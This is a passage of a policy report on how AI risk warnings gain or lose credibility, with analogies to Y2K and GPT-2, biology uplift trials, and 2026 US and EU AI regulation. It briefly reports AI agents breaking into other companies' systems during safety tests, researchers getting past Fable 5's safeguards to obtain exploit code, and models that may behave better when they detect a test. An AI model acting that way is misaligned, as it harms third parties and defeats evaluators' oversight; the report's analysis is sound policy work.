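In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes people who warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, is only a few years off. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks their predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus argues that the warnings also did harm by giving AI companies free publicity, encouraging the American government to see language models as vital to the nation's survival, and drawing attention away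 from cybercrime and deepfake pornography. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks even 10 or 20 years would be a short time to prepare.

But the passage he quotes from Mock contains no dated forecast of a catastrophe that failed to happen, and such forecasts are hard to find. The best-known appeals of 2023 were an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither gave a date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimated that year that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail before 2043. Critics also tend to treat a call for regulation as a prediction, though people can support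 precautions against a disaster without expecting it to happen soon.

Some people who warned about AI have still earned the criticism. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls on models that might threaten humanity's existence, a category it defined as starting at 10²³ training calculations. Meta had probably already passed that level with a model it gave away, and no catastrophe followed. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. People who refuse to give dates for their warnings avoid such embarrassments, but they also never build the track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence.

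### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm

Suppose an expert predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to break into hospital networks without human help. That is a forecast of capability, and a test can settle it. A prediction that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital by 2027 is a forecast of harm. It could fail even if AI had the ability, because criminals might prefer other targets or defenders might stop them. An expert who says only that criminals could do this has stated a possibility. A year without such an attack would not refute that claim, but the claim gives a minister little help, because it would be equally true if the chance were one in three or one in a million.

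Forecasts of rapid progress in AI capability have held up well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

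The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though he had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw such progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its frighteningly fast pace, was only a little too fast, as events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its speed.

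Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and chose the forecasts the article covers, so Todd is not a neutral judge. But the dates and scores are easy to check, and they seriously weaken the claim that people warning about AI exaggerated what it would soon be able to do. They do not show that those people were right about danger, because most of the forecasts concerned test results and revenue. Todd also found that, as most forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output.

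There is much less evidence on how well predictions of harm have held up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes closest to providing it. It covers 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every job better than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The participants estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of its models' dangers during 2025. The median answers were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three categories.

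If the ratings were independent, those answers implied only a 12 per cent chance that all three would rise (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30). If anything, these worried forecasters were not worried enough, though three results are very little evidence. The ratings are also companies' own judgements of what their models could help someone do. None of the questions were about actual attacks, accidents or deaths, and there seems to be no good record of forecasts about those.

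### How much credibility a failed warning should cost

Even without such a record, it is possible to work out how an observer should react when warnings come to nothing. Suppose an expert gives each of five independent harms a 10 per cent chance of happening within a year. All five will fail to happen 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so a quiet year is what the expert should expect. A rival who puts each chance at 1 per cent expects a quiet year 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). An observer who began undecided between them should now give the warner a probability of

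0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95) = 0.38, or 38 per cent.

The rival has gained ground, but the observer would be foolish to dismiss the warner. Warners who sound surer have much more to lose.

| Chance the warner gave each harm | Chance that none of the five happens, if the warner is right | Observer's confidence in the warner after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 38% |
| 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |
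| 90% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

If an expert gives a harm a 90 per cent chance and it does not happen, an undecided observer's confidence in that expert falls to 9 per cent. It would take about 24 failed warnings at 10 per cent to lower it as far. If just one of the five harms had happened, the observer's confidence in the expert who gave each a 10 per cent chance would have risen to 87 per cent.

These figures assume that the harms are independent, but many AI dangers depend on the same thing, such as whether systems can carry out long plans without help. If all five harms would happen together or not at all, a year without them counts as one failed warning and leaves the observer's confidence at 48 per cent. A critic who lists dozens of unfulfilled warnings may be counting the same one many times.

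The public seldom hears a probability. If an expert says that AI "could" cause a disaster, meaning that the chance is 10 per cent, and a journalist writes that it will, readers may later judge the expert as though the estimate had been 90 per cent.

### When a warning removes its own evidence

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If engineers warn that a dam is weak and the owner repairs it, the dam stands, just as it would if the engineers had been wrong. In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable in which a German town hires rat preventers before the year 1000. When no rats appear, the town's leaders complain that they spent a great deal of money on nothing.

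The Year 2000 bug arose because many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and lifts. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and the new year brought only minor faults, such as late Medicare payments and double charges on credit cards. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the danger had been real and the money well spent.

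We can test that conclusion by looking at places that did little to prepare. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, whose official committee on the bug first met in February 1999 and where repairs were limited to critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments planned to bring home most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries, yet neither those countries nor the many small firms that had ignored the problem had serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

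The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries which started late had learned from the leaders and made repairs faster than anyone expected. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have started late too, as Italy did. This is a good argument for any one country, but not every country could have waited for another to go first. Even Italy repaired its critical systems, so its experience does not show that those repairs were unnecessary.

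Some of the warnings about Y2K were wrong. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests late that year put the figure at 0.001 per cent. A leading consultancy had also predicted that 35 per cent of all failures would come during 1999, as organisations began accounting for the new financial year. Quiggin argues that because no critical system failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also none. Checking what the same experts predicted for an earlier date can therefore help an observer tell whether a disaster was prevented or was never likely.

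Advisers had little reason to look for such signs. Quiggin notes that anyone who recommended waiting would have been blamed for a disaster and hardly thanked for the savings, while anyone who recommended repairs could credit them if little went wrong. Both sides later assessed their own advice, since Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999 and the committee had pressed for preparations. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin complains that almost no serious research compared the costs and benefits, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

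### GPT-2 and a laboratory trial

The best-known false alarm in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have mocked the episode ever since as the time OpenAI called a harmless program too dangerous to release.

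OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be misused and gained time to study the risk, so it was not proved wrong when no wave of abuse followed. But the company cannot claim to have prevented much, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the model by August 2019, and that led to no wave of abuse either. The danger was real, but GPT-2 was not good enough to be very useful to a propagandist. Its successors are, and Marcus now lists misinformation among the real problems that talk of AGI obscures.

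Researchers can sometimes test a warning without waiting for a disaster. Companies and governments had warned that AI might help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

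Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Biology experts had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed, or about 21 people, and superforecasters had predicted 12 per cent, or about nine.

The trial is much less informative about whether AI helps. The forecasters had expected people with AI to succeed 2.25 times as often as people without it. There were only nine successes in total, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with wide uncertainty.

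The participants used models that are now more than a year out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out this danger. The trial could not rule out substantial help from the models either, so it does not show that Anthropic's caution was unwarranted.

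Results also depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems at a computer and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help. Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated AI, which is evidence against the idea that experts always exaggerate.

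### A low risk now and a 10 per cent risk later

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg points out that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether it is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

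Evan Hubinger's reply was more surprising because he still worked at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent. In the same statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low, which was also the company's official view. In August, after several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

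Hubinger's two statements are consistent because they concern different systems. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could emerge once AI systems start to improve themselves. If there is a 40 per cent chance that companies build it within ten years, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, the risk over the decade is 12 per cent, even if today's models have no chance of killing everyone. Similarly, a doctor can tell a young smoker that his lungs are healthy now and that smoking may well kill him.

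Listeners may easily take in only half of this, concluding from "low risk" that AI is safe or from "10 per cent" that a chatbot is about to kill them. Axios notes that researchers may use such a figure to express deep uncertainty, while most people would never board a plane with those odds. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Others saw Hubinger's statement as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch, and Newport called it a threat.

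The deadlines are also easy to confuse. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the world is intact in January 2031, critics may well declare both men wrong. Even if it is still intact in 2036, an observer who began undecided between Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent and a rival's of 1 per cent should still give Hubinger's a 48 per cent chance of being the right one.

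Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so people can only ever see such forecasts fail. Outsiders therefore have to judge the forecasters by their nearer-term, more modest claims, such as Hubinger's remark that AI was beginning to improve itself faster than Anthropic had expected.

Several prominent people have given figures like Hubinger's. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems by Goldman's test, because these people have read the same arguments and some of them work together.

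### Speaking up or keeping quiet

Experts who fear ridicule may say less. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose words that "sound sensible" for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

Whether experts should stay silent depends largely on how long a false alarm damages trust. Suppose that a £1 billion precaution would prevent a £50 billion disaster that has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The precaution is worth £4 billion on average (£5 billion of expected losses, less its cost). If the government heeds experts' warnings 80 per cent of the time, a warning is worth £3.2 billion. But the warning has a 90 per cent chance of being a false alarm. If a false alarm means the government heeds the next such warning only 60 per cent of the time, that next warning loses £0.8 billion of its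 value. Experts should accept this loss if it affects one or two later warnings. If it affects five, the total loss is £4 billion, more than the first warning was worth, and they should have saved their credibility for a more likely danger.

The weather research suggests that repeated false alarms reduce trust, but usually only modestly, which is a reason to speak up. It does not justify exaggeration, because a warner who claims near certainty can lose almost all credibility after one year without a disaster. Silence can also damage experts' credibility. If they voiced their fears only to one another and a disaster followed, investigators would find the messages, and the public would learn that the experts had known of the danger and kept quiet. In White and Eiser's experiments, a concealed miss was the only mistake that made trust fall heavily.

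## How AI policy could change after a loss of trust

Governments that stopped believing AI safety experts would still have to decide which systems companies may build and sell. Judging by what governments did about beef, reactors, vaccines, drugs and aircraft, they could take four courses:

- They could halt or ban some kinds of AI until developers show that they are safe.
- They could require a licence from a state body that does its own testing.
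- They could divide, with each party, industry or country choosing its own experts, so that no assessment settles anything.
- They could discount warnings and relax the rules.

This list is inferred from analogous cases, because public trust in AI safety experts has not yet fallen widely and lastingly enough in any country to count as a collapse. The events of 2026 test it only partly.

### Which mistakes lead where

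A halt would most plausibly begin with a failure that evaluators missed and nobody could explain. Suppose an AI agent shuts down part of a power grid after several evaluators had passed it. If investigators trace the fault to one product, the government can withdraw it. Otherwise, officials will not know which other systems share the fault, and stopping all of them may look like the only safe choice. Aviation regulators were in a similar position when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, before anyone knew the cause.

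Legislators are more likely to respond to a danger that experts missed by requiring licenses if some public body earned credit for its handling of the danger. A government tester who had warned about the AI agent would give them someone to trust, as Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, did in 1962. Legislators also need a bill they can pass while the public is still angry, and Congress already has several draft AI bills.

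False alarms are more likely to lead to looser rules. If officials hold back one model after another and no danger appears, companies can count their lost sales, but nobody can point to a disaster that the delay prevented. Research on weather warnings suggests trust would decline slowly.

Either kind of mistake could produce rival experts if people disagreed about which one experts had made. When a government blocks a model and nothing bad happens, people can disagree about whether the danger was real, as they did over the Year 2000 bug. Each side then has a reason to prefer the experts who agree with it.

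Other pressures could break this pattern. A government whose hospitals and tax offices depend on AI would struggle to ban it after a regulator missed a danger, and might give that regulator more power, as Congress did with the FAA. A government that rejects its experts' advice also needs other experts to turn to. American states could reject the CDC's vaccine schedule because pediatricians already had their own.

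Rivalry with China creates pressure for weaker AI rules. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on new models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69 per cent of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, though 81 per cent put safety before innovation. A miss could also speed up development. The United States responded to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 by spending far more on science, and it might respond to a Chinese AI attack the same way.

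Lobbying can also block a law that most voters want. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the race. Because both sides spent heavily, it is hard to tell what effect the money had, but other legislators may well take his loss as a warning.

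### From dismissing warnings to acting on them

The Trump administration took office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the administration rescinded rules from Joe Biden's presidency and argued that too much regulation would slow innovation. These moves are weak evidence of distrust in experts, because the administration had commercial and ideological reasons to deregulate regardless of what experts thought.

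In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI then began to act on them. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release.

People who have discounted many warnings may therefore still respond to a demonstration. Officials believed Anthropic when it called its own model dangerous, but soon doubted its assurances about safeguards. It can be sensible to trust a company's warnings more than its assurances, since a warning may reduce its sales and an assurance helps it sell. This is less sensible if the warning also serves as advertising, as some critics suspect.

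If officials had kept dismissing the risks, they would have lost the benefit of evaluations they could have acted on. An institute can keep testing models and finding real dangers after ministers stop reading its reports. If the government also cuts the institute's budget, the testers will find other jobs, and hiring a new team is likely to take longer than restoring a rule.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

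On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

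Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

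Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

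If this account is right, the order was a false alarm. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the government had given it only verbal evidence when it made its first statement. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That could justify a delay even if the safeguards were better than any rival's.

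The withdrawal is clearer evidence of distrust of a company than of distrust of experts. Officials overrode an assessment that government testers had contributed to, but they did so because of other researchers' findings. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

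The administration may have acted for reasons other than safety. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had earlier designated Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" after a dispute over military use of its models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Transformer* wrote that it was hard to tell whether the administration feared the model or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

Fable 5's customers went 19 days without whatever it could do better than its rivals. In an early test, the payments company Stripe had used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken engineers more than two months. The weaker models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale, so the halt did little to keep that ability from attackers.

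A ban that ends only when developers show that a system is safe could last indefinitely, because passing every test cannot rule out very rare failures or the possibility that the system behaves better when it detects a test.

### Licensing without a law

Trump's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release them widely. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now comply with such requests because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also made the case in Lawfare, where he asked which models the system covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

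Some free-market critics had worries similar to those of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warned that the review process could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The government can also impose what amounts to a licence through the terms on which it buys AI, as Tillipman (2026) pointed out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*.

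Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit with no plausible basis in statute. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that wants its product back on sale within weeks may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

De facto licensing means that the government no longer leaves release decisions to the companies. It is not evidence that officials distrust experts, because they need experts to carry out the reviews. But outsiders cannot tell how far the experts' findings determine the result, because the administration has kept secret the review rules it finished in early August. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

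Some secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test could help both attackers and developers who want to train a model to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability at which a model needs review. Without public rules, a president could reward a friendly company or punish a hostile one and claim safety as the reason. Conner imagines a government that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but refuses the other party's.

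An official licensing system could still fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a government testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, or 30 a year. If the agency can run two evaluations at a time and each takes four weeks, it can finish 26 a year, and the backlog grows by four each year. Officials would have to delay useful models, shorten the tests or let some models through untested.

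### Auditors and bills

In September the administration tried a gentler approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on the 29th, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies agreed to stricter internal controls and outside assessments in place of new federal rules.

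Under the pledges, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its pledge even if its auditor took years to report.

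The accord may be a response to public distrust of AI companies, but it shows little distrust by the administration, since it lets the companies hire their own auditors. It also gives experts more work, so it shows no distrust of them.

Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

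| Proposal | How it would control developers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and public reports, but no binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

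The MONITOR Act most resembles the 1962 drug law. The SAFE AI Act would also allow a partial halt, since a regulator could set the limit on capabilities very low. All three proposals reflect distrust of companies and confidence in experts who do not answer to the developer.

Their supporters disagree about who those experts should be. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI policy organisation Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". He argued that rigid rules would not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Commenting on another framework that relied on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that this market hardly exists yet. It thought a government body might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading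 developers to examine.

### Europe and the risk of rival experts

The European Commission already has legal powers that American regulators lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had broken into other systems during testing.

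Such investigations would show some distrust of the companies, since the Commission evidently does not consider their own accounts of these incidents enough. But a regulator with new powers might investigate any serious incident routinely. The investigations also would not show distrust of experts, since the Commission would need them to interpret the evidence. The rules may not even cover this kind of testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the law's exemption for research put it beyond the Commission's reach.

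European and American officials could come to rely on rival experts. If the Commission's evaluators called a company's test environment unsafe after American officials had accepted it, Washington might treat the finding as an attack on an American firm. President Trump took a similar view when Canada was slow to approve American business jets. LawAI reports that Germany is also setting up its own AI Security Institute. Having more institutes is useful if they test separately and share their results, as aviation regulators mostly do, but they become rivals if each government accepts only its own institute's findings. The secret American rules make such rivalry more likely, and Conner asks whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

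Countries would struggle to keep an agreement on dangerous AI without evidence that they all accept. Suppose the United States and China each promised not to release models that could help make a biological weapon. If an American institute then found that a Chinese model had this ability, the Chinese government might suspect an attempt to hold back a competitor. The American government would be just as suspicious of a Chinese finding, and each would have a reason to break the agreement first.

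American politicians have not split along party lines over AI as they did over vaccines. Candidates from both parties campaigned against AI's expansion in 2026, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The parties could still come to disagree after a disaster, particularly if one of them had approved the model that caused it.

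States could then become rival authorities. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the proposals *Transformer* compared in December would override stronger state laws. Keeping those laws protects people in some states if the federal regulator is weak, but it also allows a split like the one over vaccines.

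### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes much faster than drugs or reactors. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI system can complete to a professional standard. The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent the following summer, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time they might apply to systems quite unlike those they were written for. Rules passed after a loss of trust could therefore be too closely based on the last failure to prevent the next one.

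AI also has few independent assessors. A country that stopped believing AI companies might find that the remaining experts had trained at those companies or depended on them for access. It could still order a halt, but would not know when to lift the halt. This shortage of independent experts makes a crude response more likely than in aviation, where Europe and Canada could run their own test flights.

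AI developers hold most of the important evidence about their systems, including unreleased models, internal test results and records of what agents did. Drug and aircraft makers also knew their products best, but doctors could count the babies a drug had injured, and investigators could recover flight recorders after a crash. If AI developers respond to distrust by disclosing less, even good assessors will have less evidence to work with.

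AI is in some ways easier to control than earlier technologies. Outsiders can test a released model, as Amazon's researchers did, and this costs much less than testing a reactor. A company can also switch off a model on its own computers within hours, whereas nobody could recall beef that people had already eaten. Governments may therefore try short halts more readily than they did with earlier technologies. Halts would not work for models that people have already downloaded and can run themselves.

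### Whether less deference would be an improvement

Many critics of AI developers would welcome a loss of trust, at least in assessors whom the developers pay. After the agents' break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said, "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient," and called for mandatory incident reports and investigations. Even Anthropic says the government should have the legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

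It is reasonable to defer less to assessors whose employers profit from a favourable answer, even before anything goes wrong. The histories of thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX strongly support this view, since in both cases people relied on assurances from the manufacturer's own staff. It would be better to make this change early than to wait for a disaster to force it.

But independent testers are not always competent. Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had gained internet access because of a mistake by Irregular, an outside company. Government testers also have their own interests, since the government may want to beat China or punish a critic.

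Whether a loss of trust in company assessors improves policy depends on who takes over the decision. The public gains if a public body with enough skilled staff and a legal right to the developers' evidence takes over. If the distrust spreads to everyone who evaluates AI, or if no such body exists, politicians will have to guess. In June 2026 the United States had capable testers at CAISI, but no law specifying when their findings should keep a model off the market.

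## Practices that protect the credibility of risk assessments

Even a public regulator with skilled staff and full access to developers' evidence would sometimes misjudge an AI system, and people would then have to decide whether to keep believing the regulator. Assessors in other fields have found ways to make mistakes rarer or less damaging to trust. These methods are worth copying only if they help good assessors more than bad ones. A confident manner helps both equally, as the British public learned after ministers wrongly assured them during the BSE crisis that beef was perfectly safe.

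### Stating uncertainty in numbers

Officials often keep quiet about uncertainty because they expect to lose trust by admitting it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated their trust in the figure and in the people who wrote the report it came from.

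The researchers ran three more experiments, with 4,249 participants in all, and pooled the results. The table shows how each way of stating uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that a typical person who read the verbal statement trusted the figure less than about 71 per cent of those who saw the figure alone did. For the range, the share was about 56 per cent, and 50 per cent would mean no effect. People who disliked immigration trusted migration statistics less than others did, but stating the uncertainty affected both groups similarly.

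The researchers also tested this on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

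Ranges have drawbacks too. Halving or doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought a figure was, so an assessor who gives a very wide range has to explain what that means. According to a review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges also suggested dishonesty and incompetence to between 8 and 20 per cent of participants in several studies, although they suggested honesty and competence to between 25 and 49 per cent.

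Giving a range with an estimate can help preserve trust later, if things turn out worse than expected. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns told 2,165 British adults in December 2020 how safe or effective an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine was, and gave some of them a range as well. They then reported new data that were worse than the estimate but just inside the range. People who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 people either a certain or an uncertain government announcement, followed by conflicting information. Those given the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations.

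An uncertainty range protects an assessor's credibility only if the actual outcome falls within it. Rasmussen's reactor study stated a margin of error, but its reviewers were sure the margin was far too small.

Admitting a known drawback has a bigger downside than admitting uncertainty. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) described imaginary vaccines to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read a plain statement of the drawbacks, for example that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read only that it was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects. Openness made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* explains that vague reassurance also lowered willingness,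 while reducing trust and encouraging conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that the open version reduced willingness only slightly more than the vague one, so an authority that hid the drawbacks would have gained very little.

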